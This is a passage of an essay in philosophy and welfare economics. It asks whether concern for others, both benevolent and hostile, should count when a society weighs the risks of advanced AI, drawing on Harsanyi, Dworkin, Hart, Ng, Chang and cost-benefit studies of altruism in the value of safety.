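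W(both get the fruit they like) = W(only the first does) + W(only the second does)

When only one person's fruit varies, society's ranking has to match that person's, so each term on the right is that person's utility times a weight. This reasoning requires that neither person cares what the other gets. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk can assume this because they follow the philosopher John Broome and state the theorem in terms of what is good for each person. But Harsanyi stated it in terms of preferences, and he says that most people's personal preferences are not completely selfish.

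Harsanyi's exclusion rule can contradict his Pareto condition. Suppose everybody belongs to one of two feuding communities. Each person would gain 1 unit from success and lose 4 in a catastrophe, but would also get 3 units of satisfaction from the destruction of the other side. They would accept a risk of up to 50% with that satisfaction counted, but only 20% without it. At a 30% risk everybody wants to go ahead, so by the Pareto condition society should. Harsanyi's rule excludes the 3 units, so under it society should refuse. The refusal seems right even though it overrules a unanimous public, since nobody who wished both communities well would help them gamble on each other's deaths.

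Sen and Williams point out in their introduction that anyone who values personal preferences more highly than external ones has given up welfarism (the view that only utility matters in judging an outcome) and therefore utilitarianism. An exclusion rule goes further by giving some preferences no value.

Harsanyi could answer by correcting preferences before applying the Pareto condition to them. The theorem still holds if the corrected preferences satisfy the consistency conditions, which they do if each person's utility splits into separate parts for self and others. But he had called the original Pareto condition "very weak and hardly objectionable", and that description doesn't fit the revised one. Only someone who already accepted the exclusion rule would have a reason to accept the revised condition, so the theorem can't support the rule. New theorems on what society can consistently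 do with preferences about others appeared in 2025 and 2026. In Mori's theorem, society has to follow a person's preference between two options only when everyone else's prospects are the same under both.

Harsanyi's other argument for utilitarianism doesn't support the rule either. He asks which society someone would choose if they had an equal chance of ending up in each person's position, with that person's tastes. Someone who might end up as the embittered neighbour has some reason to count the neighbour's satisfaction, so the exclusion of hostile preferences seems to rest entirely on the appeal to goodwill.

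### From hostile preferences to all preferences about others

Harsanyi later adopted a much wider rule. In a note to the 1992 paper, he writes that society should exclude "all other external preferences", citing his 1986 essay. External preferences, in Dworkin's sense, are preferences about what other people should have, whether kind or cruel. Ng (1999), in *Utility, informed preference, or happiness*, reports that Harsanyi took the same position in a 1995 article, excluding even altruistic preferences.

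The note deals mainly with what Harsanyi calls extraneous desires, which are about things that hardly affect a person's own life, such as conditions in the distant future. He isn't sure that an individual's own utility needs to exclude them, because a sensible person would give them very low priority anyway. That seems doubtful for extinction, since some people object to it mainly because future generations would be lost, and Carl cares far more about what happens after humanity than about his own death. The wider rule excludes Carl's wish whether or not he bears anyone ill will, but it also excludes Ben's fear for his daughter.

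Goodwill can't justify this extension, since my goodwill towards Ben doesn't stop me from helping him protect his daughter. Ng, an economist who describes himself as Harsanyi's follower, justifies it differently, by arguing that altruistic preferences cause double counting. In his example, one person cares only about his own welfare, while a second person's preferences reflect her own welfare plus half of the first person's.

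| Outcome | First person's welfare | Second person's welfare | Total welfare | Total utility, counting her concern for him |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 2 | 7 | 9 | 10 |
| Y | 6 | 2 | 8 | 11 |

Society chooses Y if it adds up preferences and X if it adds up welfare. Adding up preferences counts the first person's welfare one and a half times, once for himself and half again because she cares about him. Ng thinks this is plainly a mistake, because counting the first person's welfare once already gives it full weight.

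From here Ng argues that Harsanyi should have counted happiness instead of preferences. Harsanyi had replaced mistaken preferences with informed ones and excluded compulsive and self-deceiving ones. Ng argues that such preferences don't matter because satisfying them doesn't make people happier. If Harsanyi excludes altruistic preferences too, Ng sees no good reason not to count happiness itself. Excluding altruistic preferences would be especially awkward for Harsanyi because the 1992 paper rejects happiness as the measure of utility partly on the grounds that it leaves no room for truly altruistic action.

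But double counting is only a reason to exclude preferences about other people. It doesn't exclude what people want for themselves, which need not be happiness. Harsanyi mentions that Freud refused strong painkillers in his last illness because he would rather think in torment than be unable to think clearly. This preference concerned Freud's own life, was probably well informed and didn't aim at his happiness. To exclude it, Ng needs the further claim that only happiness is good in itself. He argues for that claim separately, and someone can reject it while accepting his point about double counting.

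Ng also thinks that Harsanyi and Dworkin exclude too much. He distinguishes "minding", where what happens to others changes how a person feels, from "concerning", where it changes only what the person prefers. To show that pure concern exists, he imagines a devil who offers you two buttons. One gives you slightly more happiness and sends everyone else to hell, while the other gives everyone a good life. You will forget the choice at once, so guilt can't affect you, but most people would still press the second button. Ng would leave such concern out when adding up social welfare but would count the feelings. If a lottery must decide which of two similar people dies, he would hope that the one with many loving relatives survives, because the relatives' grief is real suffering.

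In a sudden extinction nobody would be left to grieve, so none of Ben's 20 units would count as feelings. But he might spend years dreading his daughter's death while companies built the technology. Suppose the dread costs him 1 unit whether or not a catastrophe follows. His own gain is 2 and his own loss is 8, so he comes out ahead only if

2(1 − p) − 8p − 1 > 0

which means that p must be below 10%. Harsanyi's later rule would put Ben's tolerance at 20% if it ignored the dread as part of his concern for his daughter. Ng's would put it at 10%.

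## Dworkin's external preferences and the charge of double counting

Harsanyi took the idea of an external preference from Dworkin's 1977 book *Taking Rights Seriously*. Dworkin contrasts external preferences, which are about what others should have, with personal preferences, which are for one's own enjoyment of some goods or opportunities (quoted in Chang 2000, *A Liberal Theory of Social Welfare*).

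Dworkin's example is a state law school that refuses black applicants. A white applicant might support the policy because he will face less competition, which is a personal preference, because he despises black people, which is an external one, or for both reasons. External preferences can also come from sympathy. Chang describes a white man who is pleased when black people succeed but more pleased when other white people do, because he identifies with them more readily. Dworkin would not count this man's sympathies either, nor would he count moral disapproval, such as a wish to ban contraception for everyone.

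A vote for or against going ahead with advanced AI can reflect personal preferences, external preferences or both. Ann's wish for a cure is purely personal, while Carl's wish for machine successors is external. The benevolent gambler wants cures mostly for other people but partly for herself, so her vote is mixed. Ben's vote against is also mixed, because 20 units of his loss concern his daughter and the rest concern his own life.

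Chang points out that Dworkin never says what counts as a "good". If Ben's daughter's survival is a good that he enjoys, his fear for her becomes personal and the distinction breaks down. Chang suggests that Dworkin must mean something narrower, perhaps only a person's own sensory or physical experiences. Ben would not experience his daughter's death in a sudden extinction, so on this reading his 20 units are external. The *Preference* entry in The Penguin Dictionary of Philosophy reports that critics have doubted whether there is a clear line between personal and external preferences.

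### The argument from equality

Dworkin argues in his 1981 essay *Is There a Right to Pornography?* that deciding policy by adding up preferences is appealing because it seems to treat people as equals. It counts everyone's preferences and weights them only by intensity. The method would lose its appeal if officials gave some people's preferences less weight because those people were unpopular.

Dworkin argues that external preferences bring this inequality back. Once officials count them, a person's chance of getting what she wants depends on how other people feel about her as well as on what they want for themselves. Officials can no longer tell those who lose out that the procedure treated them as equals.

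Dworkin imagines a community that includes a woman called Sarah. If its constitution gave her preferences twice the weight of anyone else's, nobody would call it neutral. Suppose instead that the constitution is neutral, but many people love Sarah and strongly want her preferences to count double. They are unhappy whenever she gets less than that would give her. If officials count this unhappiness, Sarah will receive much more than she otherwise would, and he thinks this defeats equality just as the biased constitution would.

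Suppose Sarah and a friendless man both need the last dose of a drug. He would gain 30 units from it and she would gain 10. If 25 admirers would each gain 1 unit from her recovery, giving her the drug produces a total of 35 units, while giving it to him produces 30. Nobody wished the man harm, so Harsanyi's original rule would not change this result.

A catastrophe that kills everyone differs from the drug case because Ben's love for his daughter can't save her at the friendless man's expense. She and the friendless man live or die together, so if Ben's concern persuades society to refuse a gamble, it protects the friendless man too. Ann is the one with a complaint, since she loses her likely cure partly because other people love each other. Her loss is real, but it is less like favouritism than what happened to the man who needed the drug.

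### Whether anyone gets an extra vote

In the 1977 book Dworkin called the counting of external preferences "a form of double counting". The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart disagreed in *Between Utility and Rights* (1979), which Nino (1992) reprinted in *Rights*. For Hart, double counting means giving a Brahmin two votes and an Untouchable one. He considers a swimmer who wants a new pool and a neighbour who doesn't swim but supports the plan. Each has one preference, and officials count each preference once. If they ignored the neighbour's preference, they would be "undercounting" him, which is presumably just as bad as double counting.

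Hart adds that the charge makes no sense for hostile preferences. When the embittered neighbour takes satisfaction in the deaths of people he resents, he isn't supporting anybody else's claim, so the charge of double counting applies at most to benevolent preferences.

Chang also thinks the phrase "double counting" begs the question, because counting an external preference looks like double counting only to someone who has already decided that it shouldn't count. Dworkin later said he had used the phrase to summarise his argument, not to make it.

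Hart's reply doesn't answer Ng's version of the charge, because Ng wants to add up how well people's lives go, and the non-swimmer's support for a nearby pool shouldn't increase that total if the pool makes his life no better. Hart is concerned with whether each citizen has an equal say, and someone whose view officials ignore has less of a say than others. A society therefore has to decide whether its aggregator is meant to measure welfare or to share out influence before it can tell whether counting Ben's concern is a mistake.

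In a referendum, Ben's concern for his daughter gives her no extra vote. At a 15% risk, he would vote to go ahead if he considered only himself, but he votes against because of her. He has used his one vote partly on her behalf, as any voter may.

Whether a weighted sum double counts depends on how society scales each person's figures. Suppose a society consists of Ann, Ben and Ben's daughter, and that the daughter, like Ben, stands to gain 2 or lose 8. Each person's own gain and loss then add up to 10 units. When Ben's concern adds 20, the regulator can either let his total rise to 30 or shrink all his figures so that they still add up to 10.

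| Treatment of Ben's concern | Total gain | Total loss | Joint threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left out | 13 | 17 | 43% |
| Included, with Ben's total held at 10 | 11.7 | 18.3 | 39% |
| Included, with Ben's total rising to 30 | 13 | 37 | 26% |

If Ben's total rises to 30, his daughter's death counts for 28 units, 8 from her and 20 from him, and Ben has three times as much influence as Ann. That looks like the inequality Dworkin had in mind. If his total stays at 10, Hart's reply is correct, because Ben can't use the same influence for both his daughter and himself. Keeping totals equal has the drawback of giving a person with little at stake as much influence as a person with a great deal at stake. But it lets a society count Ben's concern without giving anybody extra weight.

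### Preferences that express contempt

Hart suspected that Dworkin's real objection was not to double counting. When a majority's external preferences deny a minority some liberty, such as the freedom to form homosexual relationships, Dworkin seems to think the majority is treating the minority as inferior. Hart points out that this is an objection to what the preference expresses, so it would not apply to a generous external preference, whereas the double-counting charge applies to any preference about other people.

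Hart rejects this objection too. A minority that loses a fair vote can take the result to mean "You and your supporters are too few", and can then try to win people over. A majority may believe a minority is mistaken or sinful and still regard its members as equals, and may even act out of concern for them. Hart also complains that almost anyone can claim to show equal concern, since Dworkin elsewhere describes a conservative version that treats people as a good man would wish to be treated. Anna could say that equal concern for Ben means giving him the medicines AI might produce, and Ben could say that it means not risking his life.

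The contempt objection excludes few preferences about AI risk. Anna, who would accept a 20% risk for everyone, doesn't think Ben's life is worth less than her own, and she would face the same danger. Hart remarks that the rule "kill everyone" treats people alike just as "kill no one" does, so equality can't always explain why a policy is wrong. Similarly, a gamble on extinction can give everyone the same chance of death and still be wrong. The embittered neighbour's malice does express contempt, so the objection would exclude it, much as Harsanyi's original rule does. Ben's love would still count, and so would Carl's wish, unless he holds it because he thinks humans are worth less than machines.

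### Preferences that contradict the reason for counting them

Dworkin's 1981 essay relies on another argument that doesn't depend on double counting. He imagines a Nazi who wants Aryans to have more of their preferences satisfied, and Jews fewer, because of who they are. A utilitarian adds up preferences because she believes nobody is more entitled than anyone else to get what they want. If she is right, the Nazi's theory is false, and Dworkin concludes that utilitarian officials should try to defeat it.

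Utilitarians are usually neutral between tastes. If one person likes poetry and another likes push-pin, a children's game, nothing in the utilitarian theory of justice favours the person who likes poetry. Dworkin says utilitarians can't be neutral in the same way about a Nazi, because the Nazi rejects the equality that justifies counting anyone's preferences.

Dworkin anticipates the reply that a utilitarian counts the Nazi's disappointment without accepting the Nazi's theory. He calls this "too quick" because the case for satisfying as many preferences as possible rests on everybody's equal entitlement, and officials can't appeal to that case while helping to create a society that denies this entitlement.

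*External Preferences and Liberal Equality* (1994) doubts that there is a contradiction. If the Nazi's preference won, it would win through a utilitarian procedure, which would undermine his claim that his theory is true. Chang thinks "contradiction" may be an overstatement. A utilitarian can believe a view is false, argue against it in public and still feel bound to count the wishes of those who hold it. The economists Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell similarly reject fairness as a basis for policy but count people's "tastes for fairness".

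Chang finds this position awkward. An official who adopts it becomes partly a pollster, and may have to make some people worse off to satisfy a theory the official considers baseless. This seems the fairer criticism, because although the official isn't being illogical, "many people hold a false theory under which you should suffer" is a poor justification to offer the person who suffers.

Chang also notices that Dworkin's argument would exclude preferences based on any moral or political theory other than utilitarianism, because all such theories compete with it, including John Rawls's highly egalitarian theory of justice. In the dispute over AI, the argument would exclude Carl's wish if he holds it as a view about what would be best for the world. It would also exclude the conviction that nobody may risk other people's lives without their consent. However many people held that conviction,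 a regulator who followed Dworkin would count only their fears for themselves. For the conviction to affect the decision, they would have to argue that the regulator was using the wrong method.

However, the argument doesn't apply to ordinary affection. Dworkin makes it fit Sarah's case by supposing that her admirers want her preferences to count twice as much, which amounts to a theory about how to count preferences. Most people's friends just want them to be happy. Ben wants his daughter to live, and he needn't have any view about how much weight officials should give her.

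Chang therefore adds a different reason. Affection for one's family or group is partial, and an ideal observer committed to equal concern for everyone would disregard partial sympathies. This reason covers Ben's love for his daughter, but it less clearly covers someone who cares equally about every human being, since that person already shares the observer's outlook. Chang still excludes external preferences in general.

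### Laundering preferences

The political philosopher Robert Goodin named the general strategy in a 1986 essay, "Laundering Preferences", which is also a chapter of his *Utilitarianism as a Public Philosophy* (1995). According to Chang, Goodin proposes "input filters" that exclude certain classes of preference. He argues that deciding to aggregate preferences already has implications for which ones can count. If so, a regulator could exclude malice without appealing to any standard beyond satisfying people's wants.

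The case for excluding external preferences works only if people agree on why society aggregates preferences. One possible rationale is that self-interested people who didn't know their own desires or abilities would choose a society that aggregates preferences. Chang reports the philosopher Eric Rakowski's objection that excluding external preferences conflicts with that rationale. Chang responds by starting from the impartial observer instead. That is coherent, but a regulator who started from the self-interested choice would launder preferences differently or not at all.

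Chang uses a case of persecution to argue that a regulator should not give external preferences a reduced weight instead of none. If officials counted each persecutor's satisfaction at a tenth of its strength, the persecution would still be justified if the majority were ten times as large. However small the weight, some ratio of persecutors to victims would produce the same result.

Giving malice a reduced weight is much less dangerous in a shared-fate risk, because the persecutors die too. If society counts the embittered neighbour's malice at a tenth of its strength, his tolerance is 71%, compared with 69% if society ignores it. A million neighbours like him could not push the joint threshold above 71%, because each of them adds another death to the loss.

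Chang tries to reconcile exclusion with the Pareto condition by giving unanimity priority. The exclusion rule applies only when people's preferences conflict and somebody invokes the rule to protect their interests. In the feud between two communities described earlier, mutual hatred makes everyone willing to accept a 30% risk, so Chang's theory would let them go ahead. That result is hard to accept, but it would matter little in practice, because at least one of eight billion people will object, and Chang's theory then allows society to ignore the hatred.

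### When a personal preference rests on an external one

Some personal preferences exist only because of external ones. Hart mentions a white man who wants the company of white people because he is prejudiced against black people. Dworkin calls such preferences parasitic and refuses to count them. He does count preferences that involve other people only as a means, such as the law school applicant's wish for less competition. An investor who wants AI to cure the sick because healthy people buy more of his products would therefore have a personal preference. A doctor who wants the same cures out of compassion would have an external one, so the investor's reasons would count for more, which is odd.

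Dworkin would also exclude admirable preferences, such as a person's wish to have less of a good provided that other people have more. Chang thinks this goes too far. Environmentalists who recycle out of conviction get some satisfaction from it, and a planner who ignored that satisfaction would see their effort as waste to reduce. Kaplow and Shavell compare an opera singer who performs for money with one who performs only because she enjoys pleasing the audience. They say that on Dworkin's theory the second singer should not perform.

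Chang would count personal preferences whatever their source, and exclude moral views only when they concern how other people should live or what they should have. Suppose a patient would refuse any cure that came from AI because he thinks its makers gambled with people's lives. If a cure was all he could gain from AI, his gain under Chang's rule would be zero, and so would his tolerance for AI risk. Under Dworkin's rule, we would ignore his conviction and count a benefit he would turn down. Chang's rule seems better, because what medicine a person accepts is his own business.

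Personal and external preferences are often too closely mixed to separate. In his discussion of pornography, Dworkin says that more information wouldn't help, because the words people use for motives, even their own, are not precise enough to make the necessary distinctions. He suggests that a society could treat mixed attitudes towards a minority as wholly tainted and allow no restriction based on them. He prefers to forbid only those restrictions that do serious damage to someone and whose sole justification is a preference mixed with contempt for that person's character. This would permit a rule confining pornography shops to certain districts, provided customers had to travel no farther than people who buy stereo equipment or diamonds.

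AI offers no such easy compromise, since patients may die if society waits and everyone may die if it doesn't. But the right Dworkin defends, which he calls a right to moral independence, protects people from restrictions that rest on contempt for how they live. Ben wants to stop AI companies because he is afraid they will kill his daughter, not because he thinks their founders are bad people. So the right doesn't require society to ignore him, even though his fear fits the definition of an external preference.

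Votes raise the same difficulty, because a ballot doesn't show the voter's reasons. In *Taking Rights Seriously* Dworkin uses this to explain why people need rights. Where external preferences are likely to decide the outcome, a right to a particular liberty overrides the majority. Hart replies that people's rights would then depend on their neighbours' prejudices, so people would have fewer rights as their society became more tolerant. He also objects that nobody would have rights against a tyrant who never claimed to serve the general welfare. *External Preferences and Liberal Equality* adds that the argument could justify so many rights that the idea of a right would become trivial.

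Dworkin did say that this was only one possible ground for rights, but it is a ground that would give Ben very little protection. If most voters were like Ann, they could impose a 50% risk of extinction on him for purely personal reasons, without any external preference deciding the outcome. Hart observes that a utilitarian calculation can have grossly unequal results even after officials remove every external preference from it.

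### Discarding kindness along with malice

Dworkin treats kindness and malice alike to avoid judging people's characters. In the 1981 essay he says that a utilitarian who discounts some preferences because they are ignoble can no longer claim to treat people as equals. Harsanyi's original rule seems to discount preferences for that reason. Dworkin instead excludes preferences according to whom they concern, so his rule treats Ben's love for his daughter the same way as the neighbour's hatred.

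Hart's example of law reform shows how Dworkin's rule can harm a minority. England relaxed its law against homosexuality in 1967, and Hart thinks the disinterested support of liberal heterosexuals may well have decided the outcome over the opposition of other heterosexuals. Dworkin's rule would ignore the preferences of both groups. The minority might still win on personal preferences alone, since its opponents would have little at stake. But a small group whose freedom even slightly inconvenienced many people would lose the help of everyone who sympathised with it.

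One could respond that people's considered preferences deserve respect whatever they are about. Kaplow and Shavell come close to this view by counting tastes for fairness like any other tastes. Chang defends a narrower principle of autonomy, under which each person decides how to balance her own interests against her moral and altruistic aims, which is why the second opera singer may sing. But this principle gives people authority over their own lives, and a decision about AI affects everyone's. Autonomy doesn't entitle Ben to deny Ann her cure or Ann to endanger Ben. It can even be a reason to exclude some preferences. *External Preferences and Liberal Equality* notes that the philosopher Joel Feinberg excludes moralistic preferences because laws based on them take away other people's autonomy.

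The legal scholar Edwin Baker, whom Chang cites, proposes a more limited rule that would exclude external preferences when they deny the equal worth of persons and would sometimes count the rest. This follows naturally from Dworkin's case of the Nazi, whose preference officials reject because it conflicts with equality, not because it is ignoble. Rakowski finds a rule of this kind inadequate because other external preferences can also cause problems. For example, Sarah's admirers could deprive the friendless man of his drug without believing that his life was worth less than hers.

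When everyone shares a risk, affection can't make one person safer at another's expense, so Sarah's case gives little reason to reject Baker's rule. The rule would remove the neighbour's malice and could keep Ben's fear for his daughter. Someone who wanted to exclude Ben's fear would have to rely on Ng's argument that his daughter's welfare is already counted in the total.

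## How cost-benefit analysis treats concern for other people's safety

Economists argued about double counting years before Ng, because it affects how much governments spend on safer roads and cleaner air. They measure the benefit of such projects with the value of a statistical life, which is the amount people will pay for a small cut in their own risk of death, divided by the size of the cut. If 100,000 people would each pay $50 to reduce their risk by one in 100,000, the value of a statistical life is $5 million, the total they would pay to prevent one expected death.

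Typical estimates deliberately leave out altruism, as Decision Research's *Estimating the Net Benefits of Environmental, Public Health and Safety Regulations* notes. But many people would also pay to make others safer. In *Benevolence and the value of road safety*, Andersson and Lindberg (2009) cite several economists of the 1970s who thought the official value of safety should include what people would pay for others. Safety accounts for about half the estimated benefits of Swedish road projects, so including this amount or leaving it out can determine which roads get built.

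### When concern for others cancels out

Bergstrom (2004) introduces the problem in *Benefit-Cost in a Benevolent Society* with two people, Alice and Bob, who live together but keep separate budgets. For an extra $250 a month, they could rent a larger apartment with a study for Alice and a lounge for Bob. Each would pay $100 for their own room and, because they are fond of each other, $50 for the other to have theirs. Their altruistic valuations (for both rooms) add up to $300, which suggests they should move, but their private valuations (for their own rooms) add up to only $200, less than the extra rent.

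If they move and split the rent, Alice pays $125 for a lounge worth $100 to her, so she is $25 worse off. Bob loses $25 too, and because she cares about him half as much as about herself, his loss is as bad for her as losing another $12.50. The same is true for him. The $300 total was misleading because it included Alice's pleasure in Bob's enjoyment of the lounge but not her regret about the rent he pays.

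The algebra is short. Let u₁ and u₂ be two people's self-regarding utilities, and suppose each cares about the other's to degree a:

U₁ = u₁ + a·u₂

U₂ = u₂ + a·u₁

Adding the two gives

U₁ + U₂ = (1 + a)(u₁ + u₂)

Every option's total is multiplied by the same 1 + a, so the ranking is the same as if both people were selfish. (This holds even for mild hostility, where a is negative, but not if they hate each other as much as they love themselves.)

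Now suppose the first person cares about the second to degree a, while the second cares about the first to degree b. The sum becomes

(1 + b)u₁ + (1 + a)u₂

The first person's weight depends on how much the second cares about him, so the better-loved person counts for more. Ng's example is the case where b is a half and a is zero, and Dworkin objected to the same thing in Sarah's case. In a larger society, each person's weight is one plus the total concern everyone else has for her. The ranking is certain to stay the same only if everyone receives the same total concern, which isn't true of any real society.

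Bergstrom's own result, first published in 1982, doesn't depend on equal concern, because he doesn't add up the altruistic utilities. He asks whether a project's costs can be shared so that at least one person is better off and nobody is worse off. If the private valuations add up to more than the cost, it is possible to charge everyone less than the project is worth to them. Everyone then gains privately, and people who care about each other are also pleased by the others' gains. The result does depend on what he calls pure altruism, meaning that my sympathy for you is based on your own view of how well you are doing.

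A project that fails on private valuations can still make everyone better off. Suppose a father cares three times as much about his daughter as about himself, and a project would cost him 5 units and bring her 4. The project fails, yet both of them want it. But he could do better by giving her the money directly. Bergstrom therefore assumes that society has already made every transfer of money that would please both giver and receiver. With that assumption, and the usual ones about diminishing returns, private valuations correctly show whether society should provide slightly more or slightly less of something. A large change can still fail on private valuations and make everyone better off.

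*Is Sympathy an Economic Value?* (Milgrom 1993) also argues for adding up only private valuations. In Mori's summary, Milgrom's reason is the same double counting that worries Ng. That reason applies only where the total already includes the other person's consumption at the value that person puts on it. The economist Michael Hanemann objected that altruism is as legitimate a reason for valuing something as any other. He may be right, but that doesn't justify the $300 figure. An analyst can treat Alice's sympathy as legitimate, count it for Bob's rent as well as his lounge, and still conclude that they should stay where they are.

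Johansson and Kriström (2021), in *On Misrepresentation of Altruistic Preferences in Discrete-Choice Experiments*, give a proof that also covers large changes and changes in people's chances of survival. If everyone pays exactly what a project is worth to them, nobody else ends up better or worse off, so a pure altruist has no gains or losses to others to value and will pay only her private valuation.

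Surveys and referendums make altruism hard to measure because they usually charge everybody the same amount. In a numerical example from the paper, a project is worth 198 to an altruist privately and about 394 to the other person. If both must pay the same price, she will vote for the project at any price up to about 264, because the other person gains more than he or she pays. When the other person values the project less than she does, her limit falls to about 159. A referendum on AI would raise the same problem, since everyone would face the same risk whether or not it was worth it to them. An altruistic voter's answer would then depend partly on her guess about whether other people think the risk is worth taking.

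### Caring only about safety

Suppose instead that Alice wants Bob to have his lounge but doesn't care how much rent he pays, and Bob feels the same about her study. At $250, each pays $125 and gets a room worth $100 to them, plus $50 of satisfaction from the other's room. Both come out $25 ahead, so both want to move, although each would be paying more for their own room than it is worth to them.

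Economists call this kind of concern paternalistic, because it attaches to one part of another person's life regardless of how that person values it. For safety, divide each person's utility into the value of their safety, s, and the cost they bear for it, c. If each cares about the other's safety to degree a and about the other's costs to degree b, the sum is

(1 + a)(s₁ + s₂) − (1 + b)(c₁ + c₂)

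When a and b are equal, concern for others cancels out as before. When b is zero, safety gets the full extra weight, and the self-regarding sum undervalues safety. *Altruism and the Value of Other People's Safety* (Jones-Lee, 1991) proved that, for a utilitarian, people's willingness to pay for others' safety should count in full if and only if safety is all they care about in those people's lives. *Paternalistic Altruism and the Value of Statistical Life* (Jones-Lee, 1992) extended the analysis to other kinds and degrees of concern. If people care somewhat about others' costs but more about their safety, the right value lies between the self-regarding sum and the value with full extra weight. Alice and Bob would pay up to $240 for the apartment if they cared half as much about each other's rooms as about their own, but only a quarter as much about each other's money.

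The correction can also lower the value placed on safety, because people who care more about others' money than about their safety would want less spent on safety than the private valuations suggest. *Estimating an Altruism Adjusted Measure of the Value of a Statistical Life* takes this possibility into account. The correction therefore depends both on how much people care about strangers and on whether they care more about strangers' safety or their money.

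### What people say they would pay

Viscusi, Magat and Forrest (1987), in *Altruistic and private valuations of risk reduction*, surveyed 785 consumers about injuries from insecticide. They asked what people would pay for a safer product for themselves, and then for an advertising campaign that would reduce the risk equally for a larger population. For the first of two pairs of injuries, people would pay an average of $2,080 to prevent one case in their own household, $5.01 to prevent a thousand cases elsewhere in their state, and $1.72 to prevent a thousand cases in the rest of the country.

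That is half a cent per case in the state, about 1/400,000 of the amount for a case at home. But half a cent from each of a million people comes to $5,000, and Viscusi and colleagues found that the altruistic values added up to more than the private ones. Bergstrom reports that respondents in Greensboro, North Carolina, would pay on average about five times as much to reduce a hazard for the whole state as for themselves alone.

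We can't tell from these figures which kind of altruism people have. The campaign would cost other people nothing, so someone who respected those people's trade-offs and someone who cared only about their safety would both want it.

Andersson and Lindberg tried to separate the two in a 1998 postal survey of 1,950 people in the Swedish city of Örebro, of whom 55% replied. They asked each person whether they would rent an imaginary device at a yearly price between 200 and 20,000 kronor (about $25 to $2,500). The device would eliminate the risk of death or severe injury in city traffic, which was about 2 in 10,000 a year. Different groups were asked about a device for different people, and the last group was asked about a public programme with the same effect. The ranges below reflect two statistical methods.

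| Whose safety | Value compared with one's own safety |
|---|---|
| One's child | 2 to 3 times |
| One's whole household | 1.7 to 1.85 times |
| A relative or friend | 0.33 to 0.51 times |
| Everyone in the city, through a public programme | 0.33 to 0.57 times |

People who agreed to rent a device for a relative or friend were then asked whether they would rather buy a voucher for the same amount, which the other person could spend on the device or on anything else. Someone who respected the other person's priorities should like the voucher at least as much, but only 14–18% preferred it. Andersson and Lindberg cite a similar result from a Swedish experiment by Jacobsson and colleagues in 2007. Of the people willing to donate nicotine patches to a diabetic who smoked, 81% would have given less if the gift had been money.

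Both results suggest that people care more about others' safety and health than about what those others want. But respondents valued the public programme far less than a device for themselves, which doesn't fit, because the programme would have protected them as well as everyone else and people who cared about everyone's safety should have valued it more. Andersson and Lindberg suggest that respondents may have worried about the cost to their neighbours, expected a public programme to be inefficient, or enjoyed giving more than paying a fee. A 1996 study by Johannesson and colleagues found that people did take account of what a safety programme would cost other taxpayers, according to *The Value of Private Risk Versus the Value of Public Risk*. People may be paternalistic when they choose a gift but show more respect for others' budgets when they vote on a tax.

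The answers also give reason to be cautious about surveys. People in one group said they would pay no more to protect a whole household than mothers in another group would pay to protect one child. Andersson and Lindberg didn't recommend using their estimates for policy.

### Applying the result to catastrophe

If society holds back AI to protect people, it mostly gives up benefits that those same people would have received. A pure altruist who worries about strangers dying in an AI catastrophe must therefore also count the cures those strangers would lose.

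In a society of only Ann and Ben, Ann would gain 9 or lose 1 on her own account, and Ben would gain 2 or lose 8 on his. The table leaves out Ben's daughter and is based on the assumption that people care half as much about another person as about themselves.

| What they care about besides themselves | Total gain | Total loss | Joint threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 11 | 9 | 55% |
| Each other's gains and losses | 16.5 | 13.5 | 55% |
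| Ben cares about Ann's gains and losses, Ann about nothing | 15.5 | 9.5 | 62% |
| Each other's survival only | 11 | 13.5 | 45% |

When Ann and Ben care about each other's gains and losses, their risk tolerances move closer together. Ann's falls from 90% to 67% and Ben's rises from 20% to 43%, but their joint threshold does not change. A regulator would therefore reach the same decision whether it counted their concern for each other or only their concern for themselves. When they care only about each other's survival, leaving out that concern makes society accept more risk.

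The difference is much larger in a large population. Suppose eight billion people have the same average stakes as Ann and Ben, and each cares about every other person's survival a billionth as much as about their own. The total loss is then nine times as large, and the joint threshold drops from 55% to 12%. People in the insecticide survey showed far more concern than this, weighing an injury to a stranger elsewhere in the country at a little under a millionth of an injury at home. If people cared equally weakly about one another's gains, the threshold would return to 55%. The result therefore depends heavily on concern too weak for any survey to measure accurately.

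Ben cares strongly about his daughter. She stands to gain 2 or lose 8, as he does, and he counts her loss as 20, two and a half times its size to her. If he respected her trade-offs, he would also count her gain as 5, and his tolerance would be 7/35, or 20%, the same as without her. His tolerance is 7% because his concern is entirely about her survival, so he doesn't count her gain. By Jones-Lee's result, a utilitarian who adds up preferences should count that concern in full. Ng, who adds up welfare instead, would still leave it out, but it would be wrong to ignore it on the grounds that it makes no difference.

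If his daughter grew up and wanted the medicines enough to accept a 20% risk, counting his concern would mean society was holding back partly because he valued her safety more than she did. That may be right for a child, but it is harder to defend for an adult.

The cancellation also doesn't apply to preferences that don't concern anyone's welfare. People will pay to preserve whooping cranes they never expect to see, and economists call this an existence value. Johansson and Kriström treat it as a legitimate reason to pay more than one's private valuation. Someone who wants humanity to continue, whoever its future members might be, has a similar preference, and so does Carl, who wants machines to take over. Cost-benefit analysis therefore offers no general reason to exclude external preferences.

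It also does not address whether Ben gets compensation. Bergstrom regards the private test as only a first step, since it shows that a project *could* leave everyone better off if those who gained most paid enough of the cost. A road authority could at least try to share the costs that way, but AI companies have not offered to pay the people who would refuse the gamble.

### Concern for later generations

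Altruism between generations is usually one-sided, since parents care about descendants who can never do anything for them in return. This gives later generations extra weight in the simple sum. A policy that takes 12 units of welfare from the present generation and gives the next one 10 fails if each generation cares only about itself. If parents care half as much about their children's welfare as about their own, the children's gain counts as 15 instead of 10, and the policy passes.

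The economist Maya Eden reaches a different conclusion in her 2024 discussion paper, *The Irrelevance of Intergenerational Altruism for Social Discounting*. Social discounting means giving benefits less weight the later they arrive. Mori lists the paper among those that identify conditions under which counting people's preferences about others leads to the same conclusions as assuming everyone is selfish. Dworkin's argument from equality is a reason to want that result, because future people's share would then not depend on how much their ancestors cared about them.

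But extinction raises a different problem from discounting, which weighs benefits to people at different dates. After an extinction there are no later people whose preferences could be counted. If society counts only the preferences of people who will exist whatever it decides, future generations matter only because living people care about them, and a rule that ignored this concern would give them no weight at all. Someone who thinks the loss of future generations is a large part of what makes extinction bad must either count that concern or give possible people weight directly.

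### Manski's case for using people's actual preferences

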